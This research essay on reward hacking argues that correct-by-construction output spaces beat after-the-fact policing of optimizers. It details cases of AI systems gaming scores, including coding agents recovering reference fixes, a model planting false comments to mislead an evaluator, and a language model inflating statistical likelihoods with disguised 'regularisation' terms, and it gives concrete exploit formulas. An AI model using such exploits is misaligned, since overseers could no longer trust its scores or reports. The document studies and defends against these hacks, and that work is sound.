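# Correct-by-construction output spaces as an alternative to policing AI optimizers

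## How optimizers exploit scores, and three ways to stop them

Many AI systems improve by searching for outputs that earn a high score. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its outputs collect more reward. Best-of-many sampling generates a batch of outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, and an AI agent may rewrite its work until it passes a test suite. An *optimizer* is any such process, and its *output space* is the set of all outputs it can submit (the *hypothesis space*, when the outputs are models or theories of data).

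A score is a proxy for something its designers care about. The *intended semantics* of an output is what it is supposed to mean or do, and a *specification* is a formal statement of part or all of that. Problems arise when an output can score well without having its intended semantics. Designers can look for such outputs and reject them. They can also give the optimizer an output space that is *correct by construction*, meaning that every member satisfies the specification.

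*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a very small example of the gap between a score and what it is meant to measure. A simulated robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and one disposal bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The robot is meant to put the dirt in the bin, but its score comes from a simple sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, so covering a dirty cell scores as much as cleaning it.

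Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The one that covered dirt with rugs averaged a score of 24.0 and delivered nothing, while the one that did the task as intended averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 of the four units. The sensor's score was therefore almost the same for both, and slightly higher for covering the dirt. Osei then trained a neural network for 500 episodes on the sensor's score, plus a small bonus for heading toward dirt. After training, it scored 23, used two rugs and delivered nothing.

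### Reward hacking and its two sources

This is usually called reward hacking or specification gaming. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases of surprising AI behavior, most of them described first-hand by the researchers involved. Many of the cases are hacks. They define reward hacking as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward" and trace it to two overlapping sources, a flawed score and an environment that permits too much.

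The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a standard example of a flawed score. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent that scored well would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

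A benchmark based on StarCraft II produced one case of each kind. The first was a flawed score. The designers rewarded damage to enemy shields, but some shields regenerate, so the agents learned to let them recover and then hit them again. In other runs, the score reasonably rewarded winning, but the environment contained a move that nobody had meant to allow. The agents ran out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units, and StarCraft's built-in AI took over and fought the battle competently for them.

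The designers closed that exit by changing the boundary logic. As Dharna and colleagues point out, if they had instead penalized the agents for leaving, the same behavior would count as a hack of the score. How an exploit is classified therefore depends partly on how it is fixed. In a hide-and-seek environment where agents won by running away forever across an unbounded plain, the fix combined walls with a penalty for leaving the play area. A penalty alone would leave the exploit possible but lower the score for using it, whereas walls remove it from the output space.

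The environments used to train coding agents are a current example of permissive environments. Their builders take a real bug and its fix from a public software repository, roll the code back to an earlier state, and reward the agent if its patch passes hidden tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) studies what happens when the repository still contains later history, from which the agent can try to recover the reference fix without working out the bug. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) names two conditions that invite such shortcuts: task descriptions that don't list what is forbidden, and environments full of files and tools. It concedes that real deployments may be unable to avoid either.

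The ways an optimizer can exploit a score also depend on the form of its output. Unlike a steering command in a boat race, a program can act on the computer that evaluates it, and Dharna and colleagues argue that this gives optimizers more mechanisms to exploit. A program's comments can also mislead an evaluator. In one of their cases, a language model wrote programming puzzles and another model labeled the skills each puzzle required. The first model learned to put false claims about those skills in its comments, and the second copied them. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeling model only the code, without the comments.

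Some theory also supports shrinking the output space. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems of Skalse and colleagues from 2022. A proxy score is *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that some policy comes with all its slight variations, then the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones, which rate all policies alike, and ones that rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. On a finite set of policies, under a mild condition, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither of these. This is encouraging, but it shows only that such a proxy exists, not that the proxy a designer already has is unhackable.

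### Restriction, conditioning and policing

Suppose the cleaning robot is standing on dirt, and its current policy gives probability 0.6 to covering the dirt, 0.3 to vacuuming it and 0.1 to moving on.

*Restriction* removes "cover" from the list of actions. The optimizer can search the smaller space freely, but it can't find a solution that uses a rug as a cover.

*Conditioning* also rules out the rug, and it preserves the ratios between the remaining probabilities. Vacuuming goes to 0.75 and moving on to 0.25, still three to one. In general, if the model gives output *y* the probability *p(y)*, the conditioned model gives *p(y)/Z* to each valid output and zero to each invalid one, where *Z* is the total probability the original model gave to valid outputs. The purpose is to keep everything the model has learned about which valid outputs are better.

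*Policing* leaves "cover" at 0.6 and responds when it happens, by subtracting points, throwing the episode away or calling a person.

For a single choice, restriction and conditioning often happen together. Action masking, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, sets the probability of each invalid action to zero and rescales the rest (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026, *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*). On long outputs, restriction can happen without conditioning. Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid words one step at a time as a language model writes, guarantees a valid text but may not preserve the relative probabilities the model assigns to whole valid texts.

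Osei tested policing on the robot. The new training score subtracted 2 for each covering, and 2 more if the robot was still holding dirt when the episode ended. With some demonstrations of actual cleaning added to the training, the robot stopped using rugs and delivered two of the four units of dirt. Osei describes the final policy as free of undelivered pickups too, but the reported figures suggest otherwise. They show one penalized event and no covering, so the robot must have ended the episode still holding dirt. The penalty lowered the score for doing this but didn't prevent it.

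Osei also proposes a hard version, which blocks the offending actions after *K* penalized events. In this environment, the sensor's gain always equals the number of real deliveries plus penalized events, so a hard cap would guarantee that the gain exceeds real deliveries by at most *K* in every episode. Osei has not yet run this version.

In theory, policing turns into restriction if the penalty is large enough. *VAM* (2026), a case study on chess, points out that a finite penalty discourages a forbidden move, and that as the penalty goes to infinity the best policy gives the move zero probability, which is masking. In training, policing and restriction can behave quite differently. Zabounidis and colleagues show that an agent trained without a mask, having learned in a corridor that "descend" achieves nothing, applies that lesson to a staircase it has not yet reached. Under their assumptions,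 the probability of descending at the staircase shrinks exponentially with the accumulated pressure against it. A mask avoids this, provided that something can tell the agent which actions are valid at every step.

### Where "correct by construction" comes from

Dijkstra (1968) described an early version of this idea in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness*. He observed that people had been taking finished programs and trying to prove that they did what they should. He proposed instead to control how programs are produced, to get "a priori correct programs".

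In Dijkstra's example, one process puts items into a buffer and another takes them out. The requirement is that the number of items, *n*, never drops below zero. Adding an item is always safe, because if *n* ≥ 0 then *n* + 1 ≥ 0. Removing one is safe only when *n* ≥ 1, so the program must wait until then. Dijkstra derives this waiting rule from the requirement, so he builds the argument for the program's correctness along with the program. He introduced structured programming the following year. *Correct by construction* (2018) recounts that within a few years he was convinced that only formal verification of code could avert a looming software crisis.

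Dijkstra's method relies on a programmer who wants to follow it, but a type system does not. Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, gave a small language rules for assigning a type to every expression and proved that programs that satisfy the rules "cannot 'go wrong'", meaning, for instance, that they never add an integer to a truth value. The compiler checks the rules before the program runs, and the theorem holds regardless of who wrote the program or why. Type systems are therefore a more useful precedent than Dijkstra's method when the program is written by an optimizer that isn't designed to pursue the designer's intent.

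### Sound and complete

Milner acknowledged that "there are certainly useful expressions which we cannot well type". His system is sound but incomplete. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2022) gives the standard meanings of these terms for a procedure that decides whether formulas are true. A sound procedure never declares a false formula true, and a complete one declares every true formula true. Similarly, a restriction on an output space is *sound* if it admits no violating output and *complete* if it excludes no acceptable one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a restriction that admits no outputs is sound and one that admits every output is complete.

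Getting both is easy for the robot, which has six actions and a rule against one of them, but it is usually impossible for programs. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) attributes this to Henry Gordon Rice's theorem that every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable, which means no procedure can give the right answer for every program. A checker that always answers must therefore sometimes be wrong, and if it never admits a bad program, it must reject some good ones. An old example is a function that applies its argument to itself, which is harmless but can't be typed in Milner's system.

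Designers of practical restrictions mostly accept this, since wrongly rejecting a program causes some inconvenience, while a wrongly admitted program may be the exploit the optimizer ends up using. Still, soundness is always relative to a specification. A ban on rugs is sound for the specification "never cover dirt", but the robot can still pick up dirt and never deliver it.

### A check before scoring

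In one arrangement that seems to fall between restriction and policing, an AI writes programs in an ordinary language, and a checker discards any that break the rules before scoring. The AI can still write a program that breaks the rules, so the checker still has to catch it.

If the check is sound and nothing reaches the scorer without passing it, this is restriction, because the optimizer can earn reward only from programs that pass. Compilers have always enforced languages this way. Work on shields, which are safety filters between a controller and the world, supports this reading. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) distinguishes a pre-shield, which disables actions before the controller chooses, from a post-shield, which may replace the action after the controller has proposed it. The same set of permitted actions yields a sound shield of either kind, so the timing of the intervention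 is a poor test of what kind of safeguard it is.

A better test is whether a violation can get through. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) describe one safeguard that passes this test and one that fails it. They study AI-written statistical programs that inflate their reported likelihood by ceasing to describe a proper probability distribution. They define a language fragment, prove that this cannot happen within it, and note that its rules are simple enough to implement as a syntax check on top of an existing language. In a separate run, they had a language model, GPT-5.2, judge 9,203 programs. It labeled five as hacks, but the training setup penalized only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.8, so two of the five kept their reward. Any hack the judge missed would also have kept its reward, and an optimizer could learn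 to write more programs like it.

A detector can work well without being a restriction. The same researchers wrote a checker for PyMC, a Python library for statistics, and it rejected all 20 exploits they had collected. But Python lets a program alter its own objects while it runs, so they concede that the checker cannot cover everything. It is still a form of policing, though a rather good one. Much of the analysis software in everyday use has the same limitation. *Software is infrastructure* calls it "soundy", meaning sound apart from caveats that experts know about and accept. Human programmers seldom run into those caveats, but an optimizer is rewarded for finding them.

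### Four questions

Restriction, conditioning and policing require different amounts of computation. Restriction can mask an action with a single lookup. Conditioning a language model on validity requires working out how much of its probability lies on valid texts, which may be intractable, and policing requires running a checker on every candidate. An incomplete restriction also excludes acceptable outputs that a tolerant detector would have let through.

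Policing still allows the exploits its detector misses, and a sound restriction still allows those its specification fails to mention, such as the robot picking up dirt and keeping it. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can write down the intended semantics. For the robot, "dirt in the bin" is enough, but it is much less clear what to write for an AI agent whose task is to do good research.

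## The case for restriction: statistical programs that cannot inflate their own score

Good research is hard to specify, but one narrow research task, writing a statistical model of data, can be partly specified by an equation. The model assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and those probabilities must add up to 1. Every program in the language fragment that Karwowski and colleagues defined meets this requirement. This makes a strong case for restriction, because the exploit, inflating the score by violating this requirement, has an exact definition, and a few simple rules provably exclude it.

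### Probabilistic programs and marginal likelihood

Staton (2025), in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, describes probabilistic programming as "writing statistical models by writing programs", with applications that include Covid-19 and the Large Hadron Collider. A probabilistic program is a recipe for how the data might have come about, with some of the quantities left to chance. It starts with a weight of 1 and has three commands that ordinary programs lack:

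- `sample` draws an unknown quantity from a probability distribution.
- `observe` compares a data point with a distribution and multiplies the weight by the probability that the distribution gives to that point.
- `score` multiplies the weight by whatever number the programmer likes.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias three times and gets heads, heads, tails. A simple program samples the bias *b* uniformly between 0 and 1, then observes each flip as coming from a coin that lands heads with probability *b*. The weight for a particular *b* is *b*²(1 − *b*), and averaging this over all possible values of *b* gives 1/12. That average is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data under the program after averaging over everything unknown.

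Three heads get a marginal likelihood of 1/4, and so do three tails. Each of the six mixed sequences gets 1/12. The eight probabilities add up to 1, as they should.

Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm, measured in nats, so this program scores about −2.5 nats on heads, heads, tails and −1.4 on three heads.

Marginal likelihood is an attractive reward for an AI that writes models. A program with a properly normalized likelihood can't raise the probability of one dataset without lowering the probability of others, so a vague model assigns little probability to any one dataset, and an overconfident model scores very poorly when it is wrong. Researchers also use marginal likelihood to guide other kinds of search. *Sequential Monte Carlo Program Synthesis with Refinement Proposals* (2026), a workshop talk, describes searching over probabilistic programs to find an ordinary deterministic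 one, using the marginal likelihood of the input-output examples to measure how close each candidate is to the solution.

### How a fair coin can add up to 2

A program that models a single coin flip as fair gives 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, which sum to 1, and it scores −0.69 nats whichever way the coin lands. Suppose one added line uses `score` to double the weight, which adds log 2 to the log weight. The program now gives 1 to heads and 1 to tails, which sum to 2. Its score rises to 0 nats, the same as if it had correctly predicted the flip with certainty. But it still gives heads and tails equal weight, so it fits the data no better than before.

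Let *L(y)* be the marginal likelihood that a program reports for data *y*, and let *M* be the sum of *L(y)* over all the data that could have occurred (an integral, if the data are continuous). A program *likelihood hacks* if *M* differs from 1. This includes programs with *M* below 1, which lower their own score, and Karwowski and colleagues note that a hack need not raise the reward. An optimizer will favor hacks that raise the reward.

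If *M* is finite and positive, *L(y)* equals *M* times *q(y)*, where *q* is a proper probability distribution. The score is therefore log *M* + log *q(y)*. The first term has no upper limit. Only the second term measures how well the model predicts the data, and for coin flips it cannot exceed zero.

These languages include the `score` command deliberately, so that statisticians can encode expert knowledge or unusual priors, which are their assumptions about the unknowns before seeing data. The command is `pm.Potential` in PyMC, `target +=` in Stan, and `factor` in Pyro, NumPyro and WebPPL. Users of the older languages BUGS and JAGS get the same effect by adding a made-up observation of zero or one whose "probability" is the number they want.

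This is mostly harmless with a human user. Someone who wants to know the bias of a coin compares the relative weights of different biases, which stay the same if all the weights double. It matters when the total weight is the reward.

### Training a language model on marginal likelihood

Karwowski and colleagues tested whether an optimizer would find this. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, to write PyMC programs for three coin flips. The reward was marginal likelihood, capped at 20 nats. The training method, GRPO, samples programs in groups and makes those scoring above their group's average more likely.

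They did two runs, of 29 and 28 steps, which together produced 45,310 programs. About three quarters were valid.

| | 29-step run | 28-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs using `pm.Potential` | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs with a reward above 0 | 64 | 42 |
| Programs that hit the 20-nat cap | 5 | 12 |
| Highest failure rate in a normalization check | 12.5% | 20% |

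The rewards above zero are the clearest sign that something is wrong. The data are coin flips, so a valid program gives each possible sequence a probability of at most 1, and the log of that probability is at most zero. Apart from errors in estimating the likelihood, a valid program cannot get a positive reward. A reward of 20 nats corresponds to a "probability" of about 485 million.

The researchers later audited 108 positive-reward programs from these runs, including two from interrupted final steps that the totals leave out. They found numerical evidence of likelihood hacking in 86 and reached no conclusion about the other 22.

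The simplest exploit adds a constant 9.21 nats, which multiplies the likelihood of every possible sequence by about 10,000. Another adds −10 log(|*p* − 0.5| + 0.000001), where *p* is the coin's probability of heads, which comes to about 138 nats when *p* is close to one half. A third gives a bonus of 10 nats for *p* near one half and a penalty of 1,000 nats for anything else. The same formula appeared independently in three programs across both runs. The researchers cataloged ten patterns built on `pm.Potential`.

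The 138-nat bonus is labelled "regularisation", and a similar term in another program is labelled "bias_prior". Statisticians write a lot of regularization terms, so a language model that imitates their code would produce such labels even without meaning to disguise anything, though the researchers describe the first label as a disguise. In a related experiment on linear regression, the model added a term to weight larger values of the noise level *σ* more heavily, with a comment that this would "improve identifiability". The term multiplies the weight by *σ*/*e*, and the program had drawn *σ* from a distribution with no finite average, so *M* is infinite. A person could have written that line in good faith. If the language leaves out the command for adding such terms, nobody has to work out whether the author meant to cheat.

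### How strong the training evidence is

As a baseline, the researchers sampled 200 programs from each of seven untrained models and ran a heuristic exploit detector on them. It flagged 11 of the 1,400 programs (0.79 percent). They conclude that training drives violations well above this level within the first few steps.

That has some support, but the comparison is loose. Qwen3-4B is not among the seven models. The 4.6 and 3.6 percent figures count valid programs that use a particular command, while the baseline counts everything the detector flagged, as a share of all programs, including broken ones.

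The normalization checks directly measure what matters, which is whether a program's likelihoods add up to 1. Three flips have only eight possible sequences, so the researchers could sum the likelihoods over all of them. However, each check covered only 5 to 10 programs. The highest failure rate in the longer run, 12.5 percent, must therefore be one program out of eight, and the 20 percent in the other run is either one out of five or two out of ten. We can infer little about the trend from peaks that reflect one or two programs.

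The prompts also listed the scoring constructs as allowed, so the model only had to discover that using them raised its reward. One of the cataloged exploits, with a reward of 7.6 nats, comes from step 0. If the steps are numbered from zero, as they seem to be, the model wrote that program before training had changed it.

A larger regression experiment has a similar problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write Stan programs that fit a line to data, with a planned 200 training steps. In one of the hacks it found, the program added the sum of squared errors to its score, so it scored higher the further its line was from the data. That program earned a reward of 1,842, against an average of −2.86.

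But the model didn't clearly learn to do this. The estimated rate of hacking slopes upward, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from slightly below zero to 0.138. Meanwhile, the share of distinct programs fell to around 5 percent as the model settled on a few correct solutions with ordinary scores.

One of the regression prompts contained an example that scored the same data twice. The researchers had made sure that none of their examples were high-scoring hacks, and this one lowers the total score. A program from batch 120 is the same as the example except that it multiplies the second scoring term by the slope of the line, which can turn a penalty into a bonus.

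A small model trained with this reward stumbles on many forms of likelihood hacking, and they earn it enormous rewards. The evidence that training then makes hacking common is much weaker. A stronger optimizer might well hack more often, and a designer would want a safeguard that works whether or not it does.

### The rules of the safe language

The safe language has three rules, each of which blocks ways of moving the total away from 1. The table gives examples for a single coin flip or measurement.

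| Rule | What a program could otherwise do | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Observe each data point exactly once, before using it for anything else | Skip the flip, so heads and tails both keep a weight of 1 | 2 |
| | Read the flip first, then "predict" it with certainty | 2 |
| | Observe a measurement twice from the same narrow bell curve | 2.8 |
| No `score` command | Double the weight | 2 |
| No adding distributions together | Observe the flip from the sum of two fair coins | 2 |

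The rule about observing prevents most score inflation. Each data point must be observed exactly once, so a program can't skip data or count it twice. Only actual data points can be observed, which also rules out the BUGS trick of observing a made-up zero.

Observing the same measurement twice can raise a program's score, because probability densities can exceed 1. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its peak, and observing the same value twice squares this to about 16. The area under the squared curve is 2.8, while a probability distribution has an area of 1. Observing a coin flip twice can't raise the score, because it multiplies two probabilities that are at most 1.

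Programs must observe each data point before using it in any other way. This rule blocks a hack that appeared in training, in which a program computed its coin's probability of heads from the flip it was about to observe. Whichever way the flip landed, the program gave that outcome a probability close to 1. After observing a data point, a program can use it like any other variable. For example, a model can observe today's temperature and then use it to predict tomorrow's.

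Removing `score` blocks all ten cataloged patterns. The ban on adding distributions is less restrictive than it looks, because the language still allows mixtures, which are weighted averages of distributions with weights that sum to 1. For example, mixing two fair coins with a weight of one half each gives another fair coin.

The language can express common models such as linear regression, including regression with uncertain inputs. Its programs can also choose between models at random, for instance by flipping a simulated coin to decide whether a measurement comes from a narrow or a wide bell curve. In a separate study, 62 percent of existing Stan models fit the rules with at most minor changes.

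The rules reject some harmless programs. One training program observed each flip twice, but the extra observation had no effect because its distribution had a density of 1 at both possible values. The program did hack, but through `pm.Potential`. To allow harmless extra observations, a checker would have to work out the effect of each one. The appeal of these rules is that a checker can apply them just by reading the program.

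### Why every safe program adds up to 1

The soundness theorem states that *M* = 1 for every program in the safe language, whatever values its fixed inputs take. The proof uses induction to show that the smallest programs have a total of 1 and that every way of combining programs preserves this total.

The guarantee that a program cannot inflate its own score first requires every distribution to be proper. Coin flips and bell curves are proper when their parameters are valid. The language ensures this by replacing an invalid standard deviation with 1 and clipping a coin's probability to between 0 and 1. Mixtures of proper distributions are also proper because their weights sum to 1.

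There are then five cases, one for each way to build a program.

*Returning a value.* The program uses no data and leaves its weight at 1. There is nothing to sum over, so *M* = 1.

*Sampling.* Again without using data, the program draws a value from a proper distribution, meaning one in which the probabilities of all possible values add up to 1.

When a program observes a data point, the program's likelihood is the probability that some distribution gives to that point. These probabilities sum to 1 over every value the point could have taken, because the distribution is proper. If the distribution could depend on the point it scores, the sum might no longer be 1, since each term would come from a different distribution. The rules prevent this by not letting a distribution refer to data that the program has yet to observe.

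Suppose a program runs two parts in sequence. The first part observes one flip as a fair coin, and the second observes another flip with a 90 percent chance of matching the first. The probabilities are 0.45 for two heads, 0.45 for two tails and 0.05 for each mixed pair, which sum to 1. This is because the second flip's probabilities sum to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 for either result of the first flip, and the first flip's own probabilities also sum to 1.

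The general argument is the same. Because the two parts use separate data points, we can sum over the second part's data first. By the induction hypothesis, that sum is 1 for every value the first part might pass along, so the sum over the first part's data is also 1. If both parts could observe the same flip, we could not split the sum this way. With continuous data, the proof also requires swapping the order of two integrals, which is allowed because the weights are nonnegative and the measures are well behaved.

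When a program chooses between two branches, a condition that may itself involve chance selects one, and the total likelihood is a weighted combination of the two branches' likelihoods. The rules require both branches to use the same data points, so each branch's likelihood sums to 1 over those data. That leaves the two weights, which add up to the total for the condition, and this is 1 by the induction hypothesis. If one branch could skip a flip, its likelihood would sum to 2, and choosing that branch more often would inflate the program's score.

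The rules for combining safe programs resemble those that keep probabilistic circuits tractable and properly normalized. A probabilistic circuit is a network that represents a probability distribution.

The theorem applies to an idealized language with exact real numbers and no recursion, and it doesn't cover numerical overflow or failures of the algorithm that estimates the likelihood. Within those limits, it gives a much stronger guarantee than testing could. The researchers found ten ways to misuse `pm.Potential`, and a filter built from that list might miss an eleventh. The proof doesn't depend on the list or on any assumption about how capable the optimizer is, how long it searches or what data it sees.

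### What the score measures once the total is fixed

When *M* = 1, the likelihood that a program reports is a proper probability distribution *q* over the data. Suppose the data really come from a distribution *h*. The program's average score on fresh data is then

average of log *q(y)* = average of log *h(y)* − KL(*h* ‖ *q*),

where both averages are over data drawn from *h*. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far *q* is from *h*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The program has no influence over the average of log *h(y)*, so the only way to raise the average score is to reduce the divergence. Maximizing the score is the same as getting closer to the true distribution of the data.

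If a program can change the total weight *M* it assigns to all outcomes, its average score includes an extra term, log *M*. For a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, a program that treats the coin as fair averages −0.69 nats, and one that gets the bias exactly right averages −0.61. Learning the bias therefore raises the average score by only 0.08 nats. Doubling the total weight raises it by 0.69 nats, more than eight times as much, and a program can do this repeatedly. An optimizer rewarded on this score thus gains much more from inflating the weight than from learning the coin's bias.

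This restriction has a larger benefit than blocking a list of bad programs. It repairs the particular score the designers wanted to use, whereas Skalse and colleagues showed only that some unhackable proxy exists. The repair covers one part of the designers' intent, that a better average score should mean a more accurate distribution.

### Checkers for real languages

Nobody writes real statistical models in the idealized language, so Karwowski and colleagues also built checkers for the languages people use.

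SafePyMC inspects a compiled PyMC model before inference begins. It rejects models that contain `pm.Potential`, models that define their own unconstrained probability densities, and models that don't connect their observations to the data they were given. In testing, it caught 20 exploits taken from the highest-reward programs, though a ban on `pm.Potential` alone would have caught them too. The test included only one honest program, which SafePyMC accepted, so it provides almost no evidence about false alarms. In a larger check of 37,339 valid programs from across the training runs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 that had a positive reward.

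SafeStan comes closer to the theorem. Stan is a more limited language than Python, so the checker can enforce the rules by reading the program's text. The researchers put it into the training loop for 12 steps and 4,800 programs. The model was still writing PyMC, so they first translated each program into Stan and discarded the roughly 5 percent that would not translate. Simple pattern matching flagged seven of the rest for adding to their own score. SafeStan's compiler caught one more, which broke the rules by using data it had not yet observed to choose between branches. A search for suspicious scoring commands would miss that program because it contains none.

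The third safeguard, the language-model judge, also ran for 12 steps and had one notable success. It read the code and flagged a program that added a small term to its score, just under the exact normalization check's tolerance of 0.05. That check would have passed the program no matter how often it ran. This counts in favor of judges, but banning the command that added the term would also catch the program, and would leave no tolerance for an optimizer to stay under.

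The most direct comparison comes from an exact audit of programs sampled from nine runs on three coin flips. In the six runs without a safeguard, 11 of 961 programs had probabilities that did not add up to 1, compared with none of 638 in the three runs with a safeguard. If the underlying rate were the same in both groups, a difference this large would occur well under 1 percent of the time. That calculation assumes the programs are independent, but programs from the same run are not.

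Most of the 638 came from runs with the judge, though. Only 218 came from runs with the SafeStan-style check, and even if violations were as common as they were without a safeguard, there would be roughly a one in ten chance of finding none in 218. There was also little hacking to suppress, since the rate without a safeguard was just 1.1 percent, not far above the 0.79 percent the researchers had measured in untrained models by a different method.

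In the abstract published in the conference proceedings, Karwowski and colleagues nevertheless write that SafeStan "suppresses LH under optimisation pressure", where LH is likelihood hacking. That goes further than these runs justify, and the abstract of a later version claims less. In one version of the main text, they instead predict that the checkers would likely suppress the exploits if used where hacking does emerge.

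The theorem is better evidence than any of the training runs about whether a hack can earn a reward, at least to the extent that SafeStan implements the rules correctly. The runs can show whether a model still learns to write good programs when the shortcuts are gone. The researchers report that the checkers did not impair learning. This is encouraging, but the test was easy, because an honest program for three coin flips is only a few lines long and the model could write one before training started.

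## The case for conditioning: building constraints into probabilistic circuits

The rules of the safe statistical language don't distinguish good safe programs from bad ones, so a model has to learn that separately. Often, though, a trained model has already learned a lot about which outputs are better, and its main fault is that some of its outputs break a rule. Conditioning suits such a model because it removes only the invalid outputs.

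For the cleaning robot, conditioning meant rescaling two numbers. A network that answers 300 yes/no questions at once has 2³⁰⁰ possible outputs, and rescaling their probabilities requires the total probability of the valid ones. Most research on conditioning is about computing that total.

### Three labels, exactly one of them true

Suppose each photo from an animal shelter shows one animal, and a neural network gives one photo a probability of 0.6 for "cat", 0.55 for "dog" and 0.2 for "rabbit". A common method is to accept every label with a probability above 0.5. Here that gives both "cat" and "dog", which breaks the rule that exactly one label is true.

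If the network treats the labels as independent, the probability of each combination is a product of three numbers:

| Valid output | Calculation | Weight | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat only | 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.8 | 0.216 | 0.505 |
| Dog only | 0.4 × 0.55 × 0.8 | 0.176 | 0.411 |
| Rabbit only | 0.4 × 0.45 × 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.084 |
| Total | | 0.428 | 1 |

The five invalid combinations have the remaining 0.572 of the probability. "Cat and dog" alone has 0.264, more than any valid output, so choosing the most likely combination would break the rule too.

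Conditioning divides each valid weight by 0.428. The most likely answer is now "cat", with "dog" not far behind, and the ratio between them stays at 27 to 22. Dividing the original three probabilities by their sum would also make them add up to 1, but it would put "rabbit" at 0.15, which is too high because it ignores that "rabbit only" also requires the animal to be neither a cat nor a dog.

The total, 0.428, is a *weighted model count*. In logic, a model of a formula is an assignment that satisfies it, and the count is the sum of the weights of all the models. Listing them works for three labels but not for a 9×9 Sudoku, which has 6.67 × 10²¹ valid boards. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) notes that computing the count is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

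### Compiling the rule into a circuit

The rule about animals stays the same from photo to photo, and only the three probabilities change. Knowledge compilation takes advantage of this. As Darwiche and Marquis (2011) explain in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, it does as much of the work as possible in a single offline step and reuses the result for all later queries.

One way to compile the rule is to split it into cases. The formula says that at least one label is true and that no two are true together. If "cat" is true, this simplifies to "not dog and not rabbit". If "cat" is false, it simplifies to "exactly one of dog and rabbit", which splits again on "dog". The compiler joins alternative cases with OR, and joins the conditions within a case with AND. Replacing each OR with a sum, each AND with a product and each label with its probability gives this circuit:

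```
+  0.428                 exactly one of the three
├─ ×  0.216              cat, and neither of the others
│  ├─ cat          0.60
│  ├─ not dog      0.45
│  └─ not rabbit   0.80
└─ ×  0.212              no cat, and exactly one of the others
   ├─ not cat      0.40
   └─ +  0.53            exactly one of dog and rabbit
      ├─ ×  0.44
      │  ├─ dog          0.55
      │  └─ not rabbit   0.80
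      └─ ×  0.09
         ├─ not dog      0.45
         └─ rabbit       0.20
```

The computation runs from the bottom to the top, and the next photo only requires new numbers at the bottom.

For long lists of labels, a circuit also saves work by reusing results. With 1,000 labels, the direct calculation multiplies 1,000 numbers for each of 1,000 valid outputs. A circuit can instead add one label at a time and keep two running totals: the probability that none of the labels so far is true and the probability that exactly one is. After "rabbit" and "dog" these are 0.36 and 0.53. Adding "cat" changes the second total to 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.53 = 0.428. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) notes that this kind of reasoning reduces the time from quadratic to linear in the number of labels.

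### What each structural property makes computable

Swapping logic for arithmetic gives the right answer only if the circuit has the right structure.

A circuit is *decomposable* if the parts that each AND joins have no variables in common. The probability of each AND is then the product of the probabilities of its parts. The formula "cat, and exactly one of cat and dog" isn't decomposable because both parts contain cat. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.294 instead of the correct 0.27, the probability of a cat and no dog. Decomposability alone also makes it quick to check whether a formula has any valid outputs.

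A circuit is *deterministic* if no two alternatives joined by an OR can be true together, so their probabilities can safely be added. Adding the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" to evaluate "cat or dog" gives 0.6 + 0.55 = 1.15, an impossible probability. Rewriting it as "cat, or else dog and not cat" gives 0.6 + 0.22 = 0.82. If a circuit is both decomposable and deterministic, a single pass computes its weighted model count.

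A circuit is *smooth* if the alternatives that each OR joins all mention the same variables. "Cat, or else dog and not cat" isn't smooth, because the first alternative doesn't mention dogs. If we put a 1 at every leaf to count valid outputs instead of weighing them, this circuit gives 2. The correct count is 3, because the first alternative covers photos both with and without a dog. The omission doesn't matter with ordinary probabilities, since the chances of "dog" and "not dog" add up to 1, but it does matter when the weights don't. Together with decomposability, smoothness lets a circuit sum out any chosen set of variables in one pass.

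Darwiche and Marquis show that smoothing a circuit takes little computation, while the other two properties are hard to guarantee. Splitting into cases provides both. After a split on "cat", the label no longer appears in the simplified formulas, and the two cases contradict each other. But every split can double the number of formulas left to compile, and in the worst case the circuit is exponentially larger than the constraint. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) say in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* that real constraints usually repeat enough subproblems for compilation to be feasible.

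### Semantic loss encourages validity

Xu and colleagues trained networks with a *semantic loss*, the negative logarithm of the weighted model count. It is about 0.85 for the shelter photo and zero for a network that puts all its probability on valid outputs. They add it, with some weight, to the network's usual loss. They prove that, up to a constant factor, semantic loss is the only function that satisfies a short list of axioms, one of which is that tightening a rule can never lower the loss. Equivalent ways of writing a rule also give the same loss.

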